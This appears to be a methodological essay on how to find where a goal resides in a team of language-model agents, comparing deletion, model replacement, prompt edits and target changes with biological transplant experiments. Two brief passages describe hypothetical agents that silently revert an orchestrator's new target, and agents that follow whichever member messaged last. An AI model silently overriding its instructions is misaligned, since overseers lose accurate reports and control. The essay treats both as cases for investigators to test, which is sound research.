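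The teams worked on four benchmarks. PlanCraft tasks involve making items in a game based on Minecraft, WorkBench tasks involve using office software such as calendars and email, BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. Teams had five workers on PlanCraft and WorkBench and four on the others. The centralized and hybrid teams also had one orchestrator.

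Lu and colleagues calculated each agent's effect by intervening on every combination of agents, using 100 tasks and three runs. They averaged the results into Shapley values, which reflect an agent's effect in teams of every size. A negative value means that intervening on the agent lowered the team's success rate.

They summarized how concentrated these effects were with a normalized entropy. First, they ignored the signs and converted the effects into shares:

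pᵢ = size of agent i's effect / total size of all the agents' effects

Then they calculated

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where n is the number of agents. H is 0 when one agent accounts for the whole effect and 1 when all the agents have equal shares. Take an invented team of five in which deleting the orchestrator lowers the success rate by 0.80 and deleting any of the four workers lowers it by 0.05. The shares are 0.80 and four times 0.05, and H is 0.48.

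The centralized PlanCraft teams looked leader-centred under deletion (H = 0.580), but under model replacement importance looked almost evenly spread (H = 0.929).

The difference arises because deletion removes a role as well as an agent, so it measures how much the team needs an orchestrator. Without one, nobody assigns the work, guides the workers between rounds or writes the answer, and the loss is large even if many different models could have done those jobs. Replacement measures how much the team needs GPT-5.4 in that role. Another model does the same jobs with the same instructions and links, so the score falls only if it does them worse.

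Across all four benchmarks, the orchestrator's Shapley value in centralized and hybrid teams ranged from −0.16 to −0.34 under deletion and was always the lowest in the team. Under replacement, it was generally between −0.04 and +0.03.

These values are better evidence than the entropies, because H depends on the shares, not on the size of the effects. If replacing any member of the invented team changed its success rate by 0.02, up or down, H would be exactly 1. A value near 1 can therefore mean that all the agents matter equally or that none of them matters much. The second reading fits Lu and colleagues' replacements better, because the typical effect was only 0.012, which in a single comparison would be about four runs out of 300, and 46 percent of the effects were positive.

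The contrast is also less reliable when the researchers change only one agent at a time. These are the entropies for the centralized teams.

| Benchmark | Deletion, all combinations | Replacement, all combinations | Deletion, one agent at a time | Replacement, one agent at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanCraft | 0.580 | 0.929 | 0.534 | 0.387 |
| WorkBench | 0.739 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.678 |
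| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 0.984 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481 | 0.754 | 0.524 | 0.815 |

Replacement gives the higher entropy on every benchmark when all combinations of agents are tested, but the lower entropy on PlanCraft and WorkBench when agents are changed one at a time. An investigator who made only single changes to one PlanCraft team could have concluded that replacement concentrates importance.

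### A goal that every worker had

In PlanCraft, the goal is to make a particular item. Lu and colleagues named that item and listed the current inventory in every worker's prompt, along with any guidance from the orchestrator. The orchestrator was also given the task, but it had no tools for moving or smelting anything, so it could not have made the item itself.

This comes close to a test of lesion inference on a team where we know the answer. All six agents had the goal in their instructions, yet deletion still singled out the orchestrator. An investigator using the deletion scores to locate the goal would have placed it in the orchestrator. The prompts rule out that the workers failed because nobody had told them what to make, though they don't prove that the written goal guided every worker's actions.

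Part of the orchestrator's large effect may come from how researchers score a team that cannot run. Lu and colleagues note that such a team is commonly scored zero, and warn that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Their own centralized results probably have some of this problem. The token count for the PlanCraft deletions is 95.69 million whether or not it includes centralized teams of two or more workers with no orchestrator, so those teams seem to have used no tokens, which suggests that they never ran.

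If so, the orchestrator's effect in a full centralized team equals the team's entire success rate, however much the orchestrator helped. The researchers might have gotten a different answer if they had let the leaderless workers attempt the task separately, as in the independent wiring, and counted any success. An investigator needs to choose and report the rule for scoring a leaderless team before removing any agent.

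### Replacing a model leaves its instructions in place

Replacement avoids this problem because the team still runs, but the new model gets the old one's instructions. If those instructions include the sentence "keep the stock at 50", the target remains after the replacement, which seriously limits the method's use for locating a goal.

The first version of the warehouse has the 50 in the orchestrator's instructions, and the second has it in the ordering worker's. Deleting the orchestrator could not distinguish these versions. Replacing its model with another capable one cannot do so either, because the stock recovers in both. The useful intervention here is to keep the orchestrator but delete the sentence about 50 from its instructions, which affects only the first version.

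A model told to manage the stock without a number may choose its own level, so the investigator should record where the stock settles as well as whether it returns to 50. If the stock keeps returning to 65, the team can still correct disturbances, and the deleted sentence had set the level at 50.

The choice of substitute matters too. In a separate PlanCraft experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with five smaller models in turn. Agents running on the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with one of these had about the same effect as deleting it. Among three versions of another model, Qwen3, the largest did about as well as one a quarter of its size. An investigator should therefore test a substitute in the role before using it, rather than rely on its size.

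### Imagined removals

Running every combination of agents is expensive. For PlanCraft, the deletions cost about $264 per wiring on average, while using a language model to predict their results cost less than $7. But the predictions disagreed with the real results in 30 to 52 percent of PlanCraft cases. In most of these errors, the model predicted success where the real team failed.

GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, was no more accurate than GPT-5 mini and overestimated success by more. For centralized PlanCraft teams, the judges ranked the combinations in roughly the right order, but their estimates of the success rates were less accurate than guessing the average every time. Lu and colleagues also tried more elaborate judges, including one that criticized and revised its own predictions. In centralized and hybrid teams, these judges overestimated the success rate by 43 to 47 percentage points,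 when the true average was between 11 and 15 percent.

One likely reason is that the judge reads a transcript made while the missing agent was present. The other agents' good work may have depended on that agent's instructions, and the work remains in the transcript even when the judge disregards the agent. In the warehouse, a judge would see the ordering worker buying the right amount every morning and might easily predict that it would keep doing so.

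The judges did well when one agent was clearly indispensable. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder agent could write to the solution, and when the agents worked independently, the judges correctly gave teams without a Coder almost no chance of success. Imagining a removal can help an investigator decide which real removals to run first, but the resulting predictions are too optimistic to be a good guide to whether a team will recover.

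### Twins, improvements and other outcomes

On WorkBench, two of the five workers had identical roles and tools for handling customers and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. Deleting one therefore had almost no effect on the team's performance, so each looked unimportant, like the members A and B that could do each other's work. Deleting most of the other agents one at a time also had effects near zero, although the Shapley values showed that they contributed in smaller teams. In the decentralized teams, ranking agents by single deletions and ranking them by Shapley values gave results with a correlation of only 0.10.

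Single deletions generally did better than this. Across the benchmarks, they ranked agents much as the Shapley values did, using between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. Lu and colleagues recommend them when one agent clearly matters more than the others. But an orchestrator that every message passes through will clearly matter whether or not it holds a target, so its importance doesn't help locate the goal.

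Ranking the agents by how much prompt optimization helped gave yet another order. Deleting the Coder lowered success on LiveCodeBench by more than 0.60 in the independent and decentralized teams, but rewriting its instructions raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. The teams needed the Coder, but it was already close to as good as new instructions could make it. Lu and colleagues found that an agent's deletion score was a worse guide to which agent to improve than the effect of improving it. When they optimized a single agent, average success was 44.2 percent if they chose it by deletion score and 48.0 percent if they chose it by the effect of improving it.

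Prompt optimization is unsuitable for locating a target because it may add one to the prompts. The rewritten prompts often contained examples and procedures from the tasks, and one Coder prompt included solutions to particular kinds of contest problems. A program that rewrote the warehouse workers' instructions to improve persistence at 50 could write "aim for 50" into any of them.

The last experiment used MDTeamGPT, the medical team whose members could improve diagnosis but lower the ethics score. Replacing the model behind the specialist doctors reduced diagnostic accuracy slightly and raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement from any replacement. Replacing the safety reviewer's model reduced accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

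The kind of intervention mattered here as well. Replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points and preserved accuracy, while deleting three agents, chosen by their deletion scores, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The ethics test had 200 questions, so each change amounts to only eight or nine answers. Still, if the researchers had tried only deletion, they could easily have misjudged how to improve the team's ethics.

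### Putting persistence in place of task success

None of these experiments measured persistence. Lu and colleagues scored whether a team completed its task, and a team can be good at that without being able to recover from a disturbance. Their method works with any numerical score computed from the record of a run, so an investigator can score persistence instead.

In the warehouse, disturbances such as breakages, surpluses and late deliveries replace the 100 benchmark tasks, and each run scores 1 if the stock returns to 50 and 0 otherwise. The effect of an intervention is then the change in the team's persistence. Each version of the team also needs undisturbed runs, as before. The investigator could easily adapt PlanCraft by taking an ingredient out of the inventory partway through a task and scoring whether the team still makes the item.

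Persistence scores can hide a team that has stopped working, just as success scores can. The investigator should therefore record separately whether the team kept operating, for example by placing at least one order after the disturbance. If a team that places no orders never returns to 50, then

persistence = share of trials in which the team kept operating × share of those trials in which it returned to 50

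The warehouse without its orchestrator returned to 50 in 4 of 40 trials, a persistence of 0.10. If it placed orders in only 8 of those trials, it acted in 20% of trials and recovered in half of the trials in which it acted. Most of the loss would then come from the trials in which the team did nothing. Eight trials are too few to estimate the recovery rate precisely, and they may have been unusually easy ones. But a team that recovers in half the trials in which it acts probably still has some access to the target.

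### Blaming the orchestrator for failures

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* that teams with a central orchestrator are fragile mainly because the orchestrator collapses. Whether this supports locating the team's goal in the orchestrator depends on what they measured.

The researchers first ran four teams with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and labelled each failure by hand. Planning and routing errors counted against the orchestrator, and errors in using tools counted against the workers. On average, the orchestrators received 67.7 percent of the blame. The researchers didn't remove any agents, so these figures don't show what the teams could have done without an orchestrator. The categories also make this result more likely, because planning and routing are the orchestrator's job.

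Zhu, Chen and colleagues think orchestrators receive more of the blame partly because they compensate for workers' mistakes. An orchestrator can often absorb a worker's mistake by changing the plan, but this gives it more to keep track of and makes it more likely to err later. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they measured how uncertain the orchestrator was about which worker to call next, and fitted a curve to the way this uncertainty rose and fell during a task. When they replaced the workers' outputs with correct ones, the size of the swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49, which shows that much of the orchestrator's trouble had come from the workers.

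Zhu, Chen and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from changing only the orchestrator's model. With the same seven workers and 679 tasks, the team completed 7.4 percent of tasks when DeepSeek-R1 was the orchestrator and 44.1 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Model replacement had a far larger effect here than in Lu and colleagues' teams. The results are compatible, since Lu and colleagues replaced one capable orchestrator with another, while Zhu, Chen and colleagues compared more than twenty models, many of which orchestrated badly.

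So a centralized team needs a competent orchestrator to complete long tasks. This supports a fairly specific claim of necessity, because the role and its links stayed the same while the model changed. It doesn't support a claim about content, because the weak orchestrators had the same instructions, and so the same written goal, as the strong ones.

### Which intervention answers which question

To learn whether the orchestrator sets the target for everyone else, the investigator has to change the orchestrator's target and see whether the stock moves to the new target. The interventions in this table are used to answer other questions.

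| Question | Intervention | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the team keep returning to 50 without this member? | Delete the member, and run a matched control removal | The loss may come from missing links or a team that cannot run |
| Does the team need more than a message service at its hub? | Replace the orchestrator with a program that forwards messages | The team also loses planning, memory and any skill at forecasting |
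| Which of the orchestrator's functions does the recovery depend on? | Remove one function at a time, then put them back one at a time | Two functions may cover for each other |
| Does the recovery depend on the target written in its instructions? | Delete only that sentence | The number may also be in a memory, a message or another member's instructions |
| Does the team need this particular model in the role? | Replace the model and keep the instructions | The written target stays in place, and a very weak substitute amounts to a deletion |
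| Which member's instructions are most worth improving? | Optimize each member's prompt | The new instructions may contain a target that the old ones lacked |
| Which removals should the investigator run first? | Ask a language model to imagine them | The predictions tend to be too optimistic, so they need a real removal to confirm them |

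## Changing a member's goal instead of removing the member

Suppose the investigator keeps the warehouse's orchestrator but changes the 50 in its instructions to 100. If the stock climbs to about 100, the orchestrator was doing more than keeping the workers in touch. Biologists use the same approach to find out whether a part determines what happens or merely allows it.

### Switches and dials

Otchy and colleagues' permissive and instructive brain areas are examples of a more general distinction. *Permissive and instructive causality* (Branchi, 2026) compares a permissive cause to an open door, which lets people through but does not determine who passes or when. It compares an instructive cause to a moving billiard ball, whose speed, angle and weight determine how the ball it strikes will move.

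A radio has both kinds of control. Without the on-off switch a listener hears nothing, but only the tuning dial selects the station. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, relates the contrast to specificity, which in one sense is how finely someone can control an effect by varying its cause. Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, gives a formula for it:

specificity = I(Ĉ; E)

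Here E is the effect, C is the cause, and the hat means that someone set the cause instead of watching it vary. I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one thing from knowing another. If the investigator switches the orchestrator on or off equally often, the specificity is at most 1 bit. If the investigator instead gives the orchestrator eight targets equally often, and each leads to its own stock level, the specificity is 3 bits. If the stock goes to 50 whatever the target, the specificity is zero.

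Specificity alone would not show that the orchestrator sets the target. If a target of 100 reliably produced a stock of 20, and a target of 20 produced a stock of 100, the specificity in bits would be the same as if the stock had followed the target. The investigator also needs to know which way the stock moves and how far.

Calcott objects to equating instructive causes with specific ones, and discusses the embryos for which biologists first drew the distinction. Hans Spemann used the name "organizer" for a piece of tissue that triggers the development of almost an entire organized embryo. Many biologists expected the organizer to contain detailed instructions, but it turned out to send a simple signal. The complexity came from elsewhere, typically the DNA of the receiving cells. Calling an AI agent an "orchestrator" encourages the same mistake of assuming that it contains detailed instructions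 for the team.

To find out which kind of cause a signal is, biologists can alter it without stopping it. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* discusses waves of activity that cross the retina while the visual system is developing. Neighbouring cells fire together more than distant ones do, so the waves contain information that could guide the wiring of a map in the brain. But the waves might only maintain a chemical that growing nerve fibres need in order to follow a map laid down by other molecules. Stopping the waves could spoil the map in either case, so researchers change the firing pattern while the map is forming.

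Removal can also help if it is reversible. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used light to silence the primary visual cortex in 13 mice trained to detect faint patterns. Silencing it on a third of the trials made the mice much worse at the task. When the researchers instead silenced it throughout each session, the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. Either other brain areas had stopped depending on input from the cortex, or the mice had found another way to do the task. The researchers then went back to silencing the cortex on a third of the trials, and the mice again did badly on those trials. If the other areas had stopped depending on the cortex, the mice should still have done well, so Quintana and colleagues concluded that mice normally use information from the cortex and rely on other areas when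 it is unavailable.

An investigator could take the warehouse's orchestrator offline on random days, then every day, then on random days again. If the team recovered in the middle period and failed again in the last, it would normally be using something the orchestrator supplies, but that could still be the evening count rather than the goal.

### Transplanting the body clock

Hamsters in constant darkness still run on their wheels in a daily rhythm. Destroying the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a paired structure in the hypothalamus, eliminates that rhythm. The rhythm therefore depends on the nucleus, but the nucleus might be merely permissive, meaning that another part of the body keeps time and needs a signal from the nucleus to influence behaviour.

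Researchers tested this using hamsters with different inherited periods. In constant darkness, ordinary hamsters have a cycle of about 24 hours, those with one copy of a mutation called *tau* about 22, and those with two copies about 20 (Menaker, 1994, *Control of Circadian Behavior by Transplanted Suprachiasmatic Nuclei*). In 1990, Ralph, Foster and colleagues reported transplants between these types in *Transplanted suprachiasmatic nucleus determines circadian period*. They destroyed the host's nucleus, and the host lost its rhythm. They then implanted a small piece of tissue from the same region of a donor with a different period. The rhythm returned, always with the donor's period, whichever types the donor and host were.

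The host's original period did not return, so the graft did more than allow the host's own clock to work again. The surgery can't explain the new period, because the same operation produced shorter cycles with mutant donors and longer ones with ordinary donors.

*Suprachiasmatic regulation of circadian rhythms of gene expression in hamster peripheral organs* (Guo, Brewer and colleagues, 2006) gives detailed figures for a similar experiment. The host hamsters had one copy of the mutation and an average period of 22.20 hours. After destroying the nucleus, the researchers watched each animal in darkness for at least three weeks to confirm that it had no rhythm, then implanted fetal tissue from ordinary hamsters. In 21 animals, the restored rhythm had an average period of 24.06 hours. Another 22 animals received fetal tissue from the cortex instead, and none regained a rhythm, so not just any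 brain tissue could restore it.

A later experiment changed the clock without a transplant. *Circadian Chimeric Mice Reveal an Interplay* describes mice with the 20-hour mutation in which researchers deleted the mutant gene from certain cells, including those in the nucleus. The nucleus and the animals' behaviour then both followed a cycle of about 24 hours. This is closer to editing an orchestrator's target, because the nucleus stayed in place with its connections intact.

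These experiments justify saying that the nucleus sets the period of the animal's daily activity, but not that it sets everything about the body's rhythms. Menaker could not transplant phase, the time at which each cycle begins. In Guo and colleagues' hamsters, the graft restored the rhythms of clock genes in the liver and kidney but not in the heart, spleen or adrenal medulla. Even the period can change with the state of the rest of the body. One of Menaker's mutant hamsters was kept in darkness for about five months, and its cycle lengthened from about 20 hours to 27.6 and then shortened to 20.4, probably because of hormonal changes. Woodward uses the term *stability* for how well a causal relationship holds up when background conditions change.

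The answer also depends on the scale. *Circadian regulation of the PERIOD 2::LUCIFERASE bioluminescence rhythm* reports that eye tissue from six mice without a nucleus kept a normal daily rhythm in a dish. Guo and colleagues warn that putting tissue into a dish may itself start a rhythm, so this does not prove that the tissue kept time inside the animal. *Light and Cognition* reports that single neurons within the nucleus have a cycle of roughly 24 hours even when separated from the others. So the nucleus sets the period for the whole animal's behaviour, but other tissues can also keep time, and the nucleus is itself a collection of small clocks. Similarly, the orchestrator might set the warehouse's target even though one sentence sets that target for the orchestrator, and even though a worker alone would aim for its own level.

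Branchi would object to looking for the goal in any one member, because on Branchi's account the parts of a complex system influence the behaviour of the whole only permissively, and instructive causes come from outside. But this applies to emergent outcomes, which by definition no part specifies one-to-one, and Branchi makes exceptions for simpler cases such as single-gene disorders. Nobody can tell in advance whether the stock level is emergent, but if it rises and falls with the orchestrator's number, it isn't.

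### The goal-shift ratio

The *goal-shift ratio* is how far the group's outcome moves when one member's target is changed, divided by the size of that change:

goal-shift ratio = (new outcome − old outcome) / (new target − old target)

If the orchestrator's target goes from 50 to 100 and the stock settles at 95 instead of 50, the ratio is (95 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.9. A ratio of 1 means the outcome follows the member's target completely, and 0 means it does not follow it at all. In Guo and colleagues' hamsters, the period went from 22.20 to 24.06 hours after they received tissue with a period of about 24 hours, a ratio of about 1.

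Once the stock has settled at 95, the investigator should break 20 units again. If the stock returns to 95, the level the team maintains has changed. If it drifts back toward 50 instead, the new instruction probably caused a single large purchase, and something else in the team is still aiming for 50.

Small changes to the target give unreliable ratios. Suppose the settled stock varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 units, and the investigator makes 20 runs with the old target and 20 with the new one. The standard error of the ratio is about 0.03 for a change of 50 units but 0.25 for a change of 5. The change can also be too large. If the shelves hold only 80 units, the ratio for a target of 100 cannot exceed 0.6, even if every worker is trying to reach 100. Testing several targets above and below 50 would show such a limit.

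Averaging across runs can hide the fact that a team has two competing targets. Menaker describes experiments in which researchers destroyed only part of the nucleus in ordinary hamsters and implanted tissue from mutants. The animals' activity contained both the host's period and the donor's. A warehouse with two competing targets might settle at 50 in half of the runs and at 100 in the other half. Its average ratio would be 0.5, the same as for a team that always settled at 75. The investigator therefore needs to look at the separate runs.

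The member should also already have a target. Adding "keep the stock at 100" to the instructions of an orchestrator that only forwards messages might lead it to start giving orders, which would show that it could set the target but not that it did so before. The test is especially useful when several members have the same written target, as in Lu and colleagues' PlanCraft teams. Changing the item only in the orchestrator's instructions would show whether the team follows that copy or another member's.

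### Needed or not, setting the target or not

Deletion and the goal-shift ratio answer separate questions, so any combination of results is possible.

| Does the team need the orchestrator? | Does it set the target? | A plausible warehouse | Stock after deletion and a breakage | Stock after changing its target to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The orchestrator has the only copy of the target and decides each order | Stays low | Settles near 100 |
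| Yes | No | The orchestrator knows the target but only forwards counts to a worker that follows its own copy | Stays low | Stays near 50 |
| No | Yes | The leader announces the target, and the workers save it and can run the warehouse themselves | Returns to 50 | Settles near 100 |
| No | No | The orchestrator writes a weekly report, and the workers do everything else | Returns to 50 | Stays near 50 |

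Deletion would be most misleading when the workers have already copied the leader's instructions. The stock keeps returning to 50 without the leader, so an investigator might conclude that the leader had nothing to do with the target. To check, the investigator can change the leader's target to 100, give the workers time to save the new number, then delete the leader and break some stock. A return to about 100 would show that the workers are acting on a target they got from the leader.

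The result depends on when the workers copied the target. If they saved it on the first day and never checked it again, changing the leader's instructions a month later would give a ratio near zero, even though the number came from the leader. The investigator should also start fresh copies of the team with a leader that has the target of 100 from the start. A high ratio in the fresh teams and a low one in the established team would mean that the leader set the target and then lost control of it.

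### Giving back what the orchestrator supplied

In a *rescue test*, the investigator deletes a member and gives the others simple substitutes for what it supplied. If the deleted member is the orchestrator, the substitutes are a program that passes messages between the workers unchanged and the text of the task, "keep the stock at 50". Trying each substitute alone and then both together shows which the team was missing.

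Here are invented persistence scores for two warehouses whose orchestrators have been deleted. The full teams scored 0.90.

| What the workers receive | Only the orchestrator had the target | The ordering worker also had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Message relay | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Task text | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Message relay and task text | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Deleting the orchestrator gives the same result for both teams, but replacing it with a relay restores persistence in the team whose ordering worker already had the target and barely helps the other. Adding the task text to the relay restores most of the other team's persistence, so that team's orchestrator was essential only for passing messages and supplying the one-sentence task. The remaining gap of 0.10 might reflect skill at planning or forecasting.

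Because the task text gives the workers the target, the investigator can miss a copy of it that they already had. In the hamster experiments, researchers grafted tissue with a different period, which let them tell the donor's clock from the host's. The investigator can likewise give the workers a task text with a target of 70 instead of 50. If the stock returns to 70 after a breakage, the new text is setting the level. If it returns to 50, a copy of the old target has survived somewhere and still guides the orders.

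There should also be a control text, for the same reason there were grafts of cortex. It could be a sentence of similar length about keeping the aisles clear. If it helped as much as the sentence about stock, the workers may have needed only a message of some kind, whatever its content, to start working.

### Editing plans and messages

Developers already rewind teams of agents, change something and run them again. LangGraph, a software framework for agents, saves checkpoints that developers can return to, and a tool called AGDebugger lets people edit a message and continue from there. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this process to find out why teams fail.

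Their system, also called DoVer, divides the log of a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes which step went wrong and writes a correction, either to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions to a worker. DoVer then restores the team to its state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the team continue. The researchers ran each correction three times. Magentic-One worked on the tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, another set that involves finding information on the web. A team built with another framework, AG2, worked on the GSMPlus tasks, which are mathematical problems.

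| Tasks | Attempts edited | Reruns that succeeded | Edits with an inconclusive result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – |

Some failed runs would succeed on another try without any correction, so an unedited rerun from the same point is the natural comparison. Ma and colleagues did compare DoVer with two methods that prompted for improvements only after the team had given its final answer. Neither fixed any of the 26 failed runs in the set covering all levels of GAIA. This suggests that changing the orchestrator's plan or messages at the right moment can affect what the team achieves, even when its members, their roles and their links stay the same.

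The researchers counted a proposed explanation as refuted only if the agents mostly followed the correction and still made little progress. When the agents did not follow it, the result was usually inconclusive. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, corrections to the orchestrator's messages solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

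The same problem could produce a misleadingly low goal-shift ratio. If the warehouse's purchasing software rejects large orders, the stock will stay near 50 even if the workers follow the orchestrator faithfully. Before interpreting a ratio near zero, the investigator should check that the ordering worker received the new target, tried to act on it and could do so.

Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each repair the same failed run. A successful edit therefore shows one place where someone can change the result, but there may be others. The investigator should measure the goal-shift ratio for every member with a target, including the ordering worker, before saying that the orchestrator alone sets the group's goal.

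None of these experiments tested persistence, meaning whether a team that had reached a stable outcome would return to it after a disturbance. The corrections changed how the team pursued its task but not the task itself, and the researchers scored whether the team got the right answer. No published experiment appears to have changed an orchestrator's target, disturbed the team and measured the level it returned to. The tools for this exist, although Ma and colleagues report that adding save points to a framework takes considerable work. An investigator could save the warehouse team just before a breakage, make two copies, change the orchestrator's target in one of them, and let both continue.

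### Workers that resist a new target

A low ratio might mean only that the workers refused the change. They have seen months of counts near 50, so a sudden target of 100 may look like a typing error. The ordering worker might question it, ignore it or quietly change it back to 50. The orchestrator could then have a ratio near zero even if the workers normally accept every target it sends.

An open refusal will usually appear in the log, but a silent correction is easier to miss. To find out what the workers are resisting, the investigator can vary the size of the change and give a reason for it, such as a new contract that requires more stock. Workers that only reject implausible instructions should accept 60, and perhaps 100 once they know about the contract. If they return the stock to 50 whatever the new target and the reason given, the 50 probably comes from some member or shared record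 other than the orchestrator.

The investigator can also repeat the test with fresh copies of the workers that have no memory of earlier counts. If the fresh copies accept 100 and the experienced workers do not, the resistance comes from the team's history. In that case, the orchestrator set the new team's target but can no longer easily change the established team's target.

### Workers that obey the latest message

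A high ratio has a different weakness. Language-model agents generally follow instructions, so the stock might go to 100 because the workers follow whatever instruction they received last. In that case, anyone who could send them a message would have much the same control over the stock as the orchestrator.

The investigator can test this by leaving the orchestrator's target at 50 and having the booking worker send the message "aim for 100". If the stock rises as far as it did when the orchestrator's target changed, the workers are responding to the message regardless of who sent it. If they ignore the booking worker but follow the orchestrator, the orchestrator's role gives it influence over the target that other members lack.

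Even that influence does not show that the orchestrator holds a goal. It might only pass along a number that the warehouse's owner sends each morning. To test whether the target guides the orchestrator's actions, the investigator can leave its instructions at 50 but intercept one of its messages, so that the ordering worker buys 40 units too many. If the orchestrator is steering toward 50, it should reduce its orders when the next count is 90, without being told to. If it keeps sending the same messages and the ordering worker makes the correction by itself, the ordering worker is the better candidate for holding the goal.

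## What a goal spread across the members would look like under removal

A *distributed goal* is one that no single member holds or sets alone, but that depends on several members, their interaction or a shared record. An investigator may find that a team keeps returning to the same outcome whichever agent is removed, or that no single agent sets the target. Calling the goal distributed on those grounds alone means only that the search for a single member responsible found nothing. The definition covers several quite different arrangements, and removing a member should have different effects in each.

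### Five forms

Suppose that whenever the investigator removes an agent from the warehouse, a simple program with no preferences takes over its job and its links. The stock still gets counted and messages still arrive, so any change comes from losing what the agent contributed to the target.

In the simplest form, every member has a copy of the goal. All five agents have "keep the stock at 50" in their instructions, so removing one or two of them changes nothing. The PlanCraft teams were close to this, since their workers all had the name of the item in their prompts.

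The members may instead have different targets, with the team aiming for the average. Removing a member then moves the level without stopping the team from returning to it:

change in level = (old average − removed member's target) / (number of members left)

If five members want levels that average 50 and the one who leaves wanted 40, the group's level rises by 10/4, or 2.5 units. Removing a second member can add to this shift or cancel it.

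A goal can also arise only from interaction. Say the ordering worker cares about nothing but complaints from customers who have to wait, and buys one extra unit for each complaint. The booking worker cares about nothing but storage fees, and sends one unit back for each dollar of fees. If a stock of s units brings 20 − s/5 complaints and s/5 dollars in fees each day, the two workers cancel each other out when

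20 − s/5 = s/5, so s = 50

After a breakage, the stock climbs from 30 back toward 50, although nobody in the warehouse knows that number or aims for it. Removing the ordering worker makes the stock fall to zero, and removing the booking worker makes it rise to 100. Removing both leaves it at its current level.

In the fourth form, the target is in a shared record, such as a spreadsheet. Removing agents has no effect as long as at least one remaining agent can open the spreadsheet.

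In the last form, a leader and its followers support each other. The orchestrator has the target, but it keeps asking for deliveries only while the workers confirm its requests, and they confirm them only while it keeps asking. If the workers are removed, the orchestrator soon stops trying, even though its instructions still contain the target of 50.

| Form | One member removed | Two members removed | Members removed at random |
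| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy in every member | Returns to 50 | Returns to 50 | Returns to 50 until no copy is left |
| Pooled average | Returns to a slightly different level | The shifts add up or cancel | Returns, but to levels further and further from 50 |
| Interaction only | Runs to an extreme if the member took part in the interaction | Stays where it is if both parts are gone | Fails as soon as either part goes |
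| Shared record | Returns to 50 | Returns to 50 | Returns to 50 while someone can open the record |
| Mutual support | The remaining partner may give up sooner | Losing all the followers does more harm than losing one | Depends on whether a leader and enough followers remain |

Two of the rows are the same for most purposes. To tell copies from a record, the investigator has to edit the record.

### Four teams that fail in the same way

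These predictions assume that a program keeps passing messages between the members. Without that program, even a well-distributed goal can look as if it resides in the leader.

In each of four versions of the warehouse, the orchestrator prefers a stock of 50 and the workers prefer 40, 45, 55 and 60. Only the orchestrator can pass messages or open the shared record. The teams differ in how they arrive at a target.

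- In the dictating team, the orchestrator tells the workers to aim for its own number.
- In the pooling team, it sends round everyone's preferences, including its own, and the workers aim for the average of the five.
- In the relay team, it sends round only the workers' preferences, and they aim for the average of the four.
- In the record team, it reads out the number in a file, which is 50, and nobody's preference counts.

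All four teams keep the stock at 50, since the five members' preferences average 50, and so do the four workers' preferences alone. If the investigator deletes the orchestrator, all four teams stop recovering from breakages. The deletion gives the same result whether the goal is in one member, all five members, the four workers or a file.

| What the investigator does | Dictating | Pooling | Relay | Record |
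| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deletes the orchestrator | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Changes the orchestrator's preference to 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Restores the orchestrator and removes the worker who prefers 40 | 50 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 50 |
| Replaces the orchestrator with a blank relay | No return to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changes the number in the file to 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

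The blank relay is a program that forwards messages and reads out the file but has no preference. In the dictating team, it has no target to send. A worker might fall back on its own number, but none of the workers prefers 50. The other three teams stay at 50, so this replacement distinguishes the dictating team from the other three but doesn't distinguish those three from one another.

Changing the orchestrator's preference moves the pooled average further, to (100 + 40 + 45 + 55 + 60) / 5 = 60, a goal-shift ratio of 0.2. In a pooling team of five, every member has that ratio, and the five add up to 1. In the relay team, the orchestrator's ratio is zero and each worker's is 0.25, which also adds up to 1. In the record team, every member's ratio is zero. A total well below 1 is therefore a sign that something other than the members' own targets is setting the level, and the investigator should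 look for a file. This check works only if the team combines preferences by simple averaging.

It fails, for instance, if the team takes the median preference instead of the average. With the orchestrator at 100, the median of the five numbers is 55. Raising the orchestrator's number to 1,000 leaves the median at 55, whereas the average would rise to 240. One large change could therefore make the orchestrator look almost powerless, even though a change from 50 to 52 would move the stock by the same amount. Several changes of different sizes would show the difference.

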